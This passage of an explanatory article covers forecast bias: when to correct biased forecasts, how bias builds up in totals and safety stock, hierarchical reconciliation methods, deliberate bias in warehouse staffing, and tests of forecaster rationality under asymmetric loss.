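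The latest error also contains the latest shock, so correcting by it can make the forecast less accurate. If the constant has not shifted, the correction raises the three-month MSE from 131 to 512, although the forecast stays unbiased. With the shift of 10, it lowers the MSE from 727 to 512. At every horizon, the correction helps if the shift in the constant is larger than the standard deviation of one month's shock. Averaging k errors from after the shift lowers this threshold by a factor of √k, but the forecaster has to wait for those errors.

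Often the forecaster is unsure whether there has been a shift. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the constant has moved by twice the standard deviation of a shock. The expected squared shift is then 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 times the shock variance. Because this is less than the shock variance itself, the full correction would raise the expected MSE. The best partial correction uses 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, of the latest error.

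Clements and Hendry also compare correction with modelling changes in the series instead of its levels. A model of changes starts from the latest value and does not pull the forecast back to an outdated average, so it can adapt to a past shift without a correction. They cite work by Mizon in which models of UK wages, prices and unemployment were fitted to data up to 1979 and used to forecast the 1980s. Only the model of changes forecast satisfactorily. But neither approach protects against a shift that comes after the forecast, and if the slope of the trend changes, carrying the latest error forward doesn't remove all the bias.

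### How much old data to keep

Another response to a shift is to re-estimate the model from recent data only. This avoids bias from the old regime but leaves fewer observations, so the error may be larger than if the forecaster had kept some of the old data.

Suppose average monthly sales rose from 100 to 110 six months ago, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. The forecaster predicts next month's sales by averaging the most recent months. The table shows the effect of including months from before the rise.

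| Old months included | Bias | Squared bias | Variance | Added MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 3 | −3.3 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| 6 | −5.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 58.3 |
| 12 | −6.7 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| 24 | −8.0 | 64.0 | 13.3 | 77.3 |

Three old months give the lowest MSE, although they make the forecast 3.3 too low on average. Twelve old months do no better or worse than none. In general, if the level changes by d and the noise variance is σ², adding n₁ old observations to n₂ new ones helps when

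d² < σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The right-hand side is the variance of the estimated change in level, so this again compares a squared bias with the variance of the estimate that would remove it. The best share of old data in the average is σ²/(2n₂d²), which is one third here. If the formula gives more than 1, it is best to use all the old data.

Giving old data less weight can work better than choosing a cut-off. If a long history shows that the old average was 100, the forecaster can move the six-month average 40% of the way towards 100. This reduces the added MSE to 40, but the noise in each month's sales still contributes 400, so the total MSE falls only from 467 to 440.

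In practice the forecaster doesn't know the size of the shift. With six new months and a long history, the estimated shift has a standard error of 8.2, so the forecaster can't easily tell a shift of 10 from none. Keeping too much old data is risky if the true shift is larger. If sales had risen by 30, including twelve old months would add 422 to the MSE, compared with 67 for a rise of 10.

Pesaran and Timmermann study the same choice for autoregressions when the forecaster knows the date of the break. They find that the best amount of old data to use depends on the size of the break, its direction and which parameters changed. Old data sometimes even reduce the bias in the persistence estimate. With a true persistence of 0.8 and 20 observations since the break, least squares gives about 0.63 on average. If persistence was higher before the break, the older observations pull the estimate up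 towards 0.8, and both bias and variance may fall.

### Checks before applying a correction

A forecaster who has found an apparent bias can work through these checks in order:

1. **Check the target.** If the forecast is meant to be a median or a 75% quantile, a non-zero mean error may be intentional, and removing it would make the forecast worse for its purpose.
2. **Look for a cause.** A coding mistake or an outdated constant calls for a repair to the model. If the cause has already ended, refuse the correction.
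3. **Compare the mean error with its standard error.** Do this separately for each horizon and allow for overlap. Below one standard error, leave the forecast alone unless there is other evidence of bias. Between one and three, subtract the fraction 1 − 1/t². Above three, this fraction is at least 0.89, so a full correction is nearly the same.
4. **See whether the bias lasts.** Estimate the correction from the first half of the record. It would have lowered the MSE in the second half only if the later mean error had the same sign and was more than half as large. If the shop's errors averaged +19 in the first year and +11 in the second, its correction passes.
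5. **Add a slope only if it earns its place.** Test it on later forecasts, using only outcomes known at the time, against both the original forecast and a simple change of level. If the slope doesn't beat both, leave it out.
6. **Keep recording the uncorrected forecasts.** Without them, nobody can tell whether the correction is still helping. Withdraw it when the mean error of the uncorrected forecasts falls below half the correction for long enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

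## When the user needs an unbiased forecast, and when one is enough

The rules for correcting a bias apply to one forecast at a time, but many users add forecasts together. A finance department adds product forecasts to get revenue, and a warehouse adds order forecasts to plan its space. A bias too small to matter in any single forecast can make up most of the error in the total.

### Why bias matters more in totals

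Suppose a company forecasts 100 items, and the forecast errors are independent across items. Forecast A is 1 too high on average for every item, and its errors have a standard deviation of 10. Forecast B is unbiased, but its errors have a standard deviation of 10.5. For a single item, A's MSE is 1² + 10² = 101, which is lower than B's 10.5² = 110.25.

When the company adds up m items, A's biases add up to m, and squaring gives m². The random errors partly cancel, so their variance grows only in proportion to m. With a bias of b and a standard deviation of s per item,

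MSE of the total = m²b² + ms².

| Items in the total | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 110 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 1,103 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 11,025 |
| 1,000 | 1,100,000 | 110,250 |

A is better for totals of up to ten items, and B is better for larger totals. The threshold for correcting a bias also falls as the total includes more items. With 24 past errors, correcting a single item's forecast helps if its bias exceeds 0.20 standard deviations. If 100 items share the same bias and only their total matters, the threshold is s/√(24 × 100), or 0.02 standard deviations.

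This result depends on the errors being independent. A recession or a heatwave moves the sales of many products together, and shared errors don't cancel. If the errors of every pair of items have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the total is 10.9 times as large as under independence. The MSE for the total of 100 items is then 119,000 for A and about 120,200 for B, so the biased forecast is again more accurate.

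The biases must also have the same sign. In the earlier example of new products, the shrunken forecasts were 1 too low for the better sellers and 1 too high for the others. For a shop with 50 of each, these biases cancel in the total. The shrunken forecasts have an MSE of 500 for the total, compared with 800 for repeating the first week's sales. Shrinking towards the average of the products is therefore safe for a total, unlike shrinking every forecast towards zero.

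### Totals over a delivery period

Totals over time work differently. If a delivery takes L weeks, a shop has to cover L weeks of demand with the stock it has already ordered. Suppose demand varies independently from week to week around a constant level μ, with variance σ², and the shop uses the same forecast F for every week. The error in the total is L(F − μ) minus the sum of the weekly noise, so

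MSE of the total = Lσ² + L²[variance of F + (bias)²].

Estimation error builds up exactly as fast as bias, because the shop repeats the same wrong level every week. A forecaster who needs a total over several weeks therefore has no new reason to prefer an unbiased forecast to a biased one with less variance. For a new product that averages 12 a week, repeating the first week's figure gives an MSE of 40 + 100 × 4 = 440 for the ten-week total, and the shrunken forecast gives 40 + 100 × (1 + 1) = 240. Shrinking cuts the MSE by 45% over ten weeks, compared with 25% over one.

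Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted*, derive this formula for unbiased forecasts and show that common rules for setting safety stock are incorrect. Safety stock is the extra stock a company holds in case demand exceeds the forecast, and companies usually set it in proportion to the standard deviation of the error over the delivery period. Many rules multiply the variance for one period by L, as if the errors in different periods were independent. If a company forecasts with the average of the last four months and deliveries take three months, the correct standard deviation is √(3 + 9/4) = 2.29 times σ. A rule that uses only the variance of demand gives √3 = 1.73, so the company needs 32% more safety stock than the rule gives. If the rule starts from the one-month MSE instead, which includes the estimation error once, the company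 still needs 18% more. Prak and colleagues find that such rules can make safety stocks up to 30% too low.

Bias does further damage because the usual safety stock rule assumes unbiased forecasts. Suppose weekly forecast errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10, and a shop wants a 95% chance of covering demand over a four-week delivery period. It adds a safety stock of 1.645 × 20 = 33 units. If its forecasts are 3 units too low each week, 12 of those units offset the bias, and the chance of covering demand falls to 85%. With a 16-week delivery period and safety stock set by the same rule, the chance falls to 67%.

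Intel's embedded devices group stopped giving whole product families the same stock target and adopted a model that optimised stock across several stages of supply. According to *Setting Safety-Stock Targets at Intel in the Presence of Forecast Bias*, the company could not implement the model's first recommendations because the sales forecasts were biased.

### Making item and total forecasts agree

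Companies often forecast the total separately from the items, and the item forecasts rarely add up to the total forecast. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Through Trace Minimization*, call forecasts coherent if they add up exactly. Reconciliation means adjusting the forecasts to make them coherent.

Suppose the forecast for total sales is 110 and the forecasts for two products are 60 and 44, which add up to 104. The simplest method closes the gap of 6 with the adjustments that have the smallest sum of squares. It lowers the total forecast by 2 and raises each product forecast by 2, giving 108 = 62 + 46.

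Moving the less reliable forecasts further makes more sense. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best adjustment to each forecast is proportional to its error variance. With variances of 30 for the total, 10 for the first product and 20 for the second, the total falls by 3 and the products rise by 1 and 2, giving 107 = 61 + 46. Wickramasuriya and colleagues' minimum trace method (MinT) extends this to correlated errors and any number of levels. It minimises the sum of the error variances over all the series, which is the trace of the errors' covariance matrix.

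MinT assumes that the original forecasts are conditionally unbiased given the past of every series. It uses only adjustment rules that leave forecasts unchanged if they already add up. Under this assumption, the restriction keeps the adjusted forecasts unbiased, so those with the lowest variance also have the lowest MSE. If the original forecasts are biased, this justification no longer holds, because changing forecasts that already add up might make them more accurate.

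Reconciliation can also spread a bias. If the total forecast is 6 too high on average and the two product forecasts are unbiased, the simplest method leaves the total 4 too high and makes each product 2 too high. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* that a few bad forecasts can affect the whole hierarchy in this way. To limit this, they measure the size of the adjustments with a loss function less sensitive to extreme values than squared error. Others relax the unbiasedness condition or filter out biased forecasts before reconciling.

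### A regression that drops the assumption

Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026) call MinT's assumption "a very strong requirement" and drop it in *Hierarchical forecasting*. Wickramasuriya was also lead author on the MinT paper. The assumption means that nothing in the past of any series could improve any of the forecasts, but forecasters usually predict each series from its own past alone. Even the best such forecast is biased given the past of the other series, unless those series contain no additional information about the one being forecast.

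Taken literally, the assumption that the forecasts are unbiased leaves almost nothing to reconcile. If a forecast is based on the past of all the series and is unbiased given that past, it is the conditional mean. Conditional means based on the same information always add up, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

Nguyen and colleagues propose an alternative, information combination, which regresses the actual values of each series on the forecasts of all the series. Granger and Ramanathan used a similar regression to combine several forecasts of one series. The fitted forecasts add up automatically. Least squares coefficients are weighted sums of the actual values, with weights that depend only on the predictors. Since every regression has the same predictors and total sales equal the sum of product sales in every period, the coefficients for the total equal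 the sum of the coefficients for the products. The same holds for ridge regression if every series has the same penalty. The original forecasts need not be unbiased.

Nguyen and colleagues first simulated two products that share a hidden source of demand. Each original forecast was the best possible given the past of its own series. Over 10,000 one-step forecasts, the original MSEs for the two products and their total added up to 8.600. The simplest reconciliation lowered this sum to 8.583, MinT to 8.569 and information combination to 8.484, which is only 1.3% below the original.

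The gain was much larger when the forecaster of one product knew the hidden demand in advance. The summed MSE fell from 7.776 for the original forecasts to 4.343 with MinT and 3.952 with information combination. The last figure is slightly below the theoretical minimum of 4 because of chance. MinT uses only the gap between the total forecast and the sum of the product forecasts, so it couldn't use all of this forecaster's knowledge. Both simulations used the ideal coefficients, which a real forecaster would have to estimate.

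The test on real data used the number of nights Australians spent away from home each month from 1998 to 2019. The hierarchy has 112 series: the national total, seven states and territories, 27 zones and 77 regions. The table shows the change in MSE relative to the original forecasts, averaged over horizons of 1 to 12 months. The original forecasts came from ARIMA models, which include autoregressions. "Adding up" means summing the regional forecasts to get all the others.

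| Method | National | States | Zones | Regions | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up | +59% | +23% | +4% | 0% | +34% |
| Simplest reconciliation | +1% | −5% | −7% | −5% | −2% |
| MinT | +16% | 0% | −7% | −6% | +6% |
| Information combination, ridge | −6% | −11% | −15% | −14% | −10% |
| Information combination, no penalty | +300% | +360% | +380% | +411% | +341% |

The national total accounts for nearly half of the squared error in the last column, so MinT's overall loss comes almost entirely from that one series. MinT improved the forecasts for zones and regions. Adding up the regional forecasts gave poor national forecasts, which suggests that the regional errors had a large common part, though the results don't show how much of it was bias.

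When exponential smoothing produced the original forecasts, ridge regression lowered the overall MSE by 7.0%, the simplest reconciliation lowered it by 1.1% and MinT raised it by 4.8%. Information combination without a penalty raised the MSE by 2,778%. Each regression had to estimate 112 coefficients from about 120 months of data, so dropping the unbiasedness condition helped only with heavy shrinkage.

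The ridge results above are for the best of six versions with an intercept, so they exaggerate the gain. But all six lowered the average MSE, by 1 to 10% with ARIMA models and by 5 to 7% with exponential smoothing. This evidence comes from a single dataset.

Nguyen and colleagues also correct a common claim that splitting a forecast of the total among the items can never give unbiased item forecasts. In their first simulation, the two products always have equal expected sales, so half of an unbiased total forecast is an unbiased forecast for each product.

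### Medians need not add up

Requiring forecasts to add up makes sense only for means. Kolassa gives an example in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022). Two products have the same skewed demand distribution, with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. The means add up to 4, the mean of the total. The medians add up to 3.356, but if the two demands are independent, the median of the total is 3.672. To minimize the expected absolute error for each product and for the total, a forecaster must publish forecasts that don't add up.

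The median of total demand also depends on how the demands for the two products are related. It is 3.420 when their correlation is 0.78 and 3.828 when it is −0.66. Separate forecasts for the two products are therefore not enough to calculate it, even if they give the whole distribution of each. The gap between the forecast for the total and the sum of the product forecasts is larger still when the forecasts minimise percentage error. For independent demands, these forecasts are 0.693 for each product and 2.674 for the total, almost twice the sum of the product forecasts.

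Kolassa recommends judging coherent forecasts by squared error unless the distributions are symmetric. A company that reconciles its forecasts and then ranks methods by absolute or percentage error has incompatible goals. The conflict matters most for individual products in individual stores, where daily sales are low and skewed.

### When the conditional mean is enough

A planner making a decision under uncertainty sometimes needs only the mean of the distribution. *Semilinear Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes this principle, certainty equivalence, as solving an uncertain problem by setting every random variable to its expected value. It credits a 1956 paper by Simon for the classic case, in which costs are quadratic and the state of the system is a linear function of its previous state and the decision, plus a random amount.

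Suppose a shop has 20 units in stock and wants 30 left at the end of the month. It orders u units, and demand Y has conditional mean μ and variance σ². The cost is the squared gap between actual and desired stock, plus 0.1u² for handling the order. The expected cost is

E[(20 + u − Y − 30)²] + 0.1u² = (u − μ − 10)² + σ² + 0.1u².

The variance adds the same amount to the expected cost whatever the shop orders, so it doesn't affect the decision. The best order is (μ + 10)/1.1, which is 100 units if μ = 100, however uncertain demand is. If the shop plans several months ahead, the same argument applies to each month in turn, starting with the last. The lowest expected cost from each month onwards is a quadratic function of the stock plus a constant, and the uncertainty affects only the constant.

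Certainty equivalence is an argument for the conditional mean, and an unbiased forecast can be far from the conditional mean. If the shop uses a forecast F in place of μ, it orders (F + 10)/1.1, and its expected cost rises by (F − μ)²/1.1. Averaged over samples, this is

(variance of F + (bias)²)/1.1.

A shop with quadratic costs should choose the forecast with the lowest MSE, biased or not. For a new product that averages 12, using the first week's sales as the forecast adds 4/1.1 = 3.6 to the cost, while the shrunken forecast adds 2/1.1 = 1.8.

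The principle fails if the uncertainty depends on the decision. Suppose the supplier delivers a random share of each order, averaging 100% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. This adds 0.3²u² = 0.09u² to the expected cost and lowers the best order from 100 to 110/1.19 ≈ 92, so a planner who used only expected values would order too much.

Certainty equivalence can also fail when there are limits on the decision. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) shows that it still holds in this case when planning one step ahead, but over longer horizons it holds only for some starting states. For example, a shop that can't return stock has to consider whether low demand this month will leave it with more than it wants next month. That risk depends on how variable demand is, unless the shop is far enough from the limit.

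Unequal costs are the most common reason an unbiased forecast is not enough. The shop described earlier should stock the 75% quantile of demand because an unmet order costs 3 and an unsold item costs 1. Suppose it sells a steady product and an erratic one, both with normally distributed demand and a mean of 100, but with standard deviations of 10 and 40. The best stock levels are then 107 and 127. A planner who knows only the means can't tell the two products apart, and stocking 100 of the erratic one raises its expected cost from 50.8 to 63.8.

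### Adjusting the forecast or the decision

Practitioners disagree about who should add those 27 units. A blog post from the software company SAS (2010) argues that the forecast should remain an unbiased best guess, and that the planner should order extra stock if shortages are expensive, or less if stock is expensive to hold or may become obsolete.

For a single decision, the two approaches can give the same result. The shop stocks 127 whether the forecaster reports 127 and the planner orders that amount, or the forecaster reports 100 and the planner adds 27. The approaches differ when other people also use the forecast. If a finance department adds up the biased forecasts for 100 such products, it gets 12,700, although expected demand is 10,000.

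The forecaster and the planner can also both add the allowance. If the forecaster reports 127 and the planner, thinking this is the mean, adds another 27, the shop stocks 154. Its expected cost is then 60.5, almost as high as with no allowance. If the forecaster changes jobs, the remaining staff may not know how much of the 127 was allowance.

In *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019) fit the forecasting model directly to its effect on stock. They choose a value for the model's parameter, simulate the company's ordering rule on past data, and measure the gap between the achieved service level and the target. They then change the parameter and repeat until the gap stops shrinking.

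The method was tested on weekly sales of 229 products from a British manufacturer of cleaning and hygiene goods, with the last 52 of 173 weeks kept for evaluation. The model was simple exponential smoothing, which moves the forecast part of the way towards each new observation. Compared with conventional fitting, the method gave better stock results but less accurate forecasts.

This is good evidence that the most accurate forecast isn't always the most useful one, but weak evidence for biasing forecasts. The method sets how quickly the forecast reacts to new sales, and the ordering rule still adds safety stock separately. Kourentzes and colleagues argue that low bias matters more than accuracy for stock control. Their forecasts are fitted to one ordering rule and one service target, so a company that changes either may need to refit them.

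An unbiased forecast is the better default when several people use it, or when the planner knows the costs and can see how uncertain the forecast is. Biasing it makes sense when a system turns one number directly into an order or a staffing level and nobody can adjust the result. Even then, the forecaster should keep the unbiased forecast for other users.

### Deliberate bias in warehouses

Too large an adjustment can be worse than none. Sanders and Graman (2009), in *Quantifying costs of forecast errors*, simulated a warehouse that relies heavily on manual labour, using realistic costs from a case study. They tried two cost structures, each with different costs for forecasting too high and too low. Bias affected costs considerably more than the standard deviation of the forecast errors did. A bias in the cheaper direction reduced costs, but costs rose rapidly once the bias passed the best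 level, and overshooting appeared to do more damage than adding no bias. Costs were particularly high when both the bias and the standard deviation were large.

How far a forecaster can adjust a forecast before it becomes more expensive than no adjustment depends on the costs of the errors. For the shop's erratic product, the best allowance is 27 units, and only allowances above 59 cost more than none. When costs rise with the square of the error, the limit is exactly twice the best adjustment. If adjusting too far is more expensive than adjusting too little, a forecaster who isn't sure of the costs should therefore adjust by less than the best guess suggests.

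In *Impact of Bias Magnification on Supply Chain Costs* (2016), Sanders and Graman later simulated a retailer and its supplier, and again found that increases in bias cost more than increases in the standard deviation. Sharing forecasts between the two firms reduced the cost of errors mainly when the standard deviation was high, and helped much less when the bias was large. A supplier that receives a biased forecast still has to estimate the bias.

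Kim, Dekker and Heij (2018), in *Improving warehouse labour efficiency by intentional forecast bias*, looked for the best forecast bias for a Samsung Electronics warehouse in western Europe. Forecasting too high cost little because the warehouse could send temporary workers home without further pay after three hours. If a low forecast left it short of workers, it had to call in inexperienced ones at short notice.

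They compared daily forecast errors with labour efficiency over 195 working days in 2012. Labour efficiency is the labour a day's work should require divided by the labour hired. On days when the forecast was too high, efficiency was about 12% higher in loading and 3% higher in picking goods from the shelves, but no higher in packing. On a fitted curve, the best over-forecast for picking and loading was 30 to 70%, with efficiency gains of 5 to 10%.

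These comparisons don't show that adding 30 to 70% to every forecast would have the same effect. Kim and colleagues use "bias" to mean the percentage error on a single day, so a day with a positive bias is also a day when fewer orders arrived than expected. The forecasts also tended to be too low on Mondays and too high towards the end of the week. Part of the difference may therefore come from comparing quiet days with busy ones, or Fridays with Mondays. The efficiency measure also leaves out the effect on workers who lost part of a shift.

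A survey of 30 European warehouses supports the general idea, though it relies on managers' own reports. Of the 22 that planned for more workers than they needed, 17 reported productivity above 100%, compared with one of the four that planned for fewer.

Packing took 85% of the warehouse's labour, and it slowed down when goods arrived late from picking or piled up waiting for loading. In a simulation, adding one worker in picking and one in loading raised overall efficiency from 77.7% to 81.8%. This meant 11% more pickers, 50% more loaders and no more packers. Inflating the order forecast would have raised all three groups by the same percentage, so the warehouse would do better to keep the forecast unbiased and add the workers in the staffing plan.

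## Judging another forecaster's biased forecasts

People who use someone else's forecasts usually see only the forecasts and the outcomes. For decades, economists took persistent bias in such a record as evidence that the forecaster was irrational. They reasoned that if the forecasts were too low by 1 on average, adding 1 to each would have made them more accurate, so a forecaster who used information well would have done that.

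Webb points out that economists use "rational expectations" for two claims. The general claim is that people don't waste useful information. The narrower one is that they forecast the expected value of the outcome, which theorists assumed mainly because it kept their models tractable. Only the narrower claim implies unbiased forecasts. Anyone who infers irrationality from bias also assumes that the forecaster wanted to minimise squared error, could have noticed the bias at the time, was predicting the same figures the test uses, and did not change the outcome by forecasting it.

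### US forecasts in the 1970s

In *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (working paper 1983, journal article 1985), Zarnowitz tested forecasts by 79 Americans, most of them in business and finance. Each had answered at least 12 of the 42 quarterly surveys that two research organisations ran between late 1968 and early 1979. The table shows the average of the forecasters' mean errors, in percentage points per quarter.

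| Quarters ahead | Inflation: mean error | Forecasters too low | Real growth: mean error | Forecasters too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.16 | 89% | +0.04 | 66% |
| 1 | −0.30 | 96% | +0.23 | 89% |
| 2 | −0.39 | 98% | +0.26 | 86% |
| 3 | −0.49 | 99% | +0.35 | 90% |
| 4 | −0.61 | 99% | +0.53 | 98% |

The inflation forecasts made four quarters ahead were too low by about 2.4 percentage points at an annual rate. The joint Mincer–Zarnowitz test rejected unbiasedness at the 5% level for about half of the inflation records, but for only 6 to 12% of the records for the other five variables, including real growth.

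Zarnowitz also checked whether forecasters could have predicted their errors from their own earlier errors, using only figures available at the time. Among the 20 or so people with long unbroken records, about two thirds of the inflation error series were significantly autocorrelated at the 10% level, compared with about a quarter of the real growth series. This is better evidence that forecasters failed to use available information than a non-zero mean error is, because they could have seen the pattern as it developed.

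The near-unanimity in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 79 records aren't independent. The forecasters were all predicting the same decade, and they all missed the same rise in inflation. But Zarnowitz argues that difficult times don't excuse bias, because the incentive to forecast well is greatest when inflation and growth are volatile.

### Inferring costs from errors

A forecaster who loses more from errors in one direction than in the other should produce biased forecasts, as in Zellner's LINEX example. The usual test of rationality ignores this because it assumes that errors in both directions are equally bad. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) look for the loss function that would make the forecasts rational, then test whether it can explain the whole record. They published the method in 2005, and this article appeared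 in a journal in 2008.

They assume that an under-forecast of size s costs u × sᵖ and an over-forecast costs o × sᵖ, where p is 1 or 2. The evaluator chooses p and estimates

α = u/(u + o).

If α = 0.5, the two directions cost the same. If α is below 0.5, over-forecasts cost more.

The case p = 1 is lin-lin loss, for which the best forecast is the α quantile, where α = u/(u + o). A rational forecaster's outcomes therefore fall below the forecast with probability α, so the share of over-forecasts estimates α. If someone over-forecasts in 12 of 40 quarters, the estimate is 0.3, which implies that an over-forecast costs 0.7/0.3 = 2.3 times as much as an under-forecast of the same size. If the errors are independent, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/40) = 0.07. The 95% confidence interval for α runs from 0.16 to 0.44, so the cost ratio could be from 1.3 to 5.3.

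This does not yet test rationality, because some cost ratio fits any mixture of over- and under-forecasts. A test requires α to be the same in all circumstances that the forecaster could recognise in advance. Suppose unemployment had just risen before 20 of the 40 forecasts. If 5 of those 20 and 7 of the other 20 were over-forecasts, the shares of 25% and 35% would both be compatible with α = 0.3. If the counts were 2 and 10, the shares would be 10% and 50%. They would differ by 2.8 standard errors, so no single cost ratio would explain the record. The forecaster would seem to have misused the news about unemployment, whatever the costs were.

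### Forecasts of US output

Elliott and colleagues applied the method to later data from the survey Zarnowitz had used, by then called the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They studied one-quarter-ahead forecasts of nominal output growth from 1968 to 2004 by 108 people who had each made at least 20 forecasts. The forecasts were 0.60 points too low on average, at an annual rate, and 90 of the 108 people under-forecast on average.

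For these data they set p = 2, so costs rise with the square of the error. The best forecast then balances the total size of the errors in each direction, weighted by cost, and the simplest estimate is

α = (total size of over-forecasts)/(total size of all errors).

If over-forecasts add up to 20 and under-forecasts to 30, α is 0.4, which means over-forecasts count 1.5 times as much as under-forecasts. Most of the 108 estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5.

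The next table shows how many of the 108 forecasters failed the test at the 5% level, for five of the seven sets of information that Elliott and colleagues tried. If all the forecasters were rational, about five should fail by chance. "Early" figures are the second revision of the output data, and "final" figures include all revisions up to 2005.

| Information tested | Early figures, equal costs | Early figures, α estimated | Final figures, equal costs | Final figures, α estimated |
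|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last error | 30 | 14 | 36 | 8 |
| Size of last error | 19 | 5 | 32 | 5 |
| Last change in growth | 24 | 3 | 33 | 5 |
| Forecast change in growth | 36 | 14 | 42 | 13 |
| Last error and both changes | 56 | 9 | 59 | 8 |

Most of the rejections of rationality disappeared when the test allowed the losses from over-prediction and under-prediction to differ. Elliott and colleagues conclude that many earlier findings of irrationality may have come from assuming symmetric losses. They also warn that the test has little power in such short records, so passing it doesn't show that a forecaster is rational.

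The estimates of α for individual forecasters are also imprecise. If outcomes are normally distributed, α = 0.4 lowers the best forecast by only 0.16 standard deviations of the error. Detecting a bias that small usually takes hundreds of independent forecasts, and some of these forecasters made only 20. The rejections under symmetric loss may partly reflect how this type of test behaves with short records, since a Mincer–Zarnowitz test on the early figures rejected only 10 of the 108.

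### Can unequal costs excuse any bias?

An evaluator who can choose the loss function after seeing the errors can justify almost any mean error. Elliott and colleagues reply that their method adds only one free parameter, which must be plausible and fit every piece of information tested. They compare this with a puzzle in finance, where investors would need an implausible aversion to risk to explain the historical returns on shares. A cost ratio of about 1.5 is often enough to explain the bias in forecasts.

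The usual test for bias can also miss a faulty forecast, because a mistake can cancel out a deliberate bias. Suppose a forecaster's costs make it best to forecast 0.5 below the mean, but a faulty model adds 0.5 to each forecast. The mean error is then zero, so the forecaster passes the test despite using information badly.

A more serious objection is that the data may not identify the direction of the asymmetry at all. Monostoriné Grolmusz (2023) makes this argument in *Essays on Economic Forecasting Under General Loss Functions*, in a chapter written with Robert Lieli and Maxwell Stinchcombe. The method assumes that the loss depends only on the forecast error. If the loss can also depend on the level of the forecast or the outcome, very different loss functions lead to the same forecasts.

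The median minimises the expected value of |F − Y|, for which the method gives α = 0.5. If the quantity is always positive, the median also minimises the expected value of |F² − Y²| and of |log F − log Y|, because squares and logarithms keep the outcomes in the same order. If the outcome is 4, the loss based on squares is 9 for a forecast of 5 and 7 for a forecast of 3, so the over-forecast is worse. The loss based on logarithms is 0.22 for 5 and 0.29 for 3, so the under-forecast is worse. Forecasters with these opposite preferences would report the same number every time, so we could not tell from their forecasts which loss each one was minimising.

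Monostoriné Grolmusz asks users of the method to argue that only the error matters in their case, but does not recommend abandoning it. That claim is often reasonable for a shop, since an unsold item may cost the same whether sales are 100 or 200. It is harder for a central bank to defend, because missing inflation by one point may matter more when inflation is 9% than when it is 3%.

An estimated loss function also needs support from evidence other than the forecasts. Elliott and colleagues looked for it in the Livingston survey, which records where forecasters work. They expected academics to have less reason for bias than people forecasting for a firm. The academics' estimates of α were closer to 0.5, and at the 10% level the test rejected rationality with symmetric loss for none of the 6 academics, 1 of the 12 industry forecasters and 6 of the 15 bankers. These groups are too small to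 support firm conclusions. Direct evidence on forecasters' losses would be better, and Elliott and colleagues call for researchers to collect it.

A change in policy can also provide a check. According to Monostoriné Grolmusz, Carlos Capistrán applied the method to the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts and found that the asymmetry reversed when Paul Volcker, who made fighting inflation the priority, became chairman in 1979. Under Volcker, the Fed appeared to consider inflation above the target worse than inflation below it. This fits the history, but other explanations involving a change in policy might fit it too.

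### Pay and reputation

Some forecasters are rewarded for something other than accuracy. Elliott and colleagues describe several models in which forecasters differ in skill and mainly want clients to think well of them. An analyst who is afraid of being wrong alone may stay too close to the consensus. Another may exaggerate to look well informed. Both may be acting rationally when they misreport what they believe.

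These motives should produce different patterns in the forecasts than a simple asymmetric loss would. If the variance is constant and the loss depends only on the error, the asymmetry shifts every forecast by the same amount, so the Mincer–Zarnowitz slope stays at 1. Exaggeration pushes the slope below 1. If an analyst stays close to the consensus, outcomes differ from the consensus by more than the analyst's forecasts do. A poor forecaster could produce the same patterns by accident, so the judge also needs to know about the forecaster's incentives. The most useful comparison would be between forecasts that the same people make anonymously and under their own names, or before and after a change in how their employer pays them.

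The Survey of Professional Forecasters keeps its participants anonymous, so they should worry less about their reputations. But Elliott and colleagues think it plausible that participants submit the same forecasts they give to clients, in which case a bias meant for clients would carry over to the survey.

Monostoriné Grolmusz looked for such incentives in stock analysts' recommendations on two large American companies. In most cases the analysts seemed more willing to issue a mistaken "buy" than a mistaken "sell", which fits earlier findings that the profession rewards optimism. But this result came from replacing each "hold" with the analyst's previous recommendation, and other ways of classifying the holds gave different results.

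### Revised data and short records

The result of a test for bias can depend on which version of the outcome data it uses. When Elliott and colleagues ran the Mincer–Zarnowitz test on the same forecasts with the final output figures instead of the early ones, the number of forecasters rejected at the 5% level rose from 10 to 29.

Whether forecasts appear biased can also depend on the measure used to judge them. Webb describes work by Leonard and Solt on consumer price forecasts that other researchers had found to be biased. Before 1983, the official index treated mortgage interest in a way that many analysts criticised. The same forecasts were unbiased when compared with a better measure of consumer prices. Coroneo notes that data revisions make forecasts of economic growth seriously difficult to judge but are much less of a problem for inflation. A judge can check whether revisions affect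 the result by repeating the test with the figures first published.

Tests usually miss a forecaster's bias when the record is short. In Zarnowitz's data, the joint test rejected 17% of the inflation series from people who had answered 12 to 19 surveys, but 76% of those from people who had answered 20 or more. The two groups' forecasts were spread similarly over the decade, so the difference probably comes mostly from the amount of data.

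A short record can make a good forecaster look biased, especially if it covers a single large change. Suppose the average level of inflation sometimes shifts but most surprises are temporary, and a forecaster has learned from long experience that the best rule is to move the forecast by a fifth of each new error. If inflation then rises permanently by 3 points, the expected errors over the next quarters are −3, −2.4, −1.9 and so on. They average −1.6 over two years and are strongly autocorrelated, because the forecaster can't yet know that this rise will last.

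Something like this may have happened in the 1970s. The judge needs a record with several shifts in both directions to distinguish slow but reasonable learning from a fixed bias. Reasonable learning produces under-forecasts after rises and over-forecasts after falls, whereas a fixed cost asymmetry biases forecasts in the same direction after both.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

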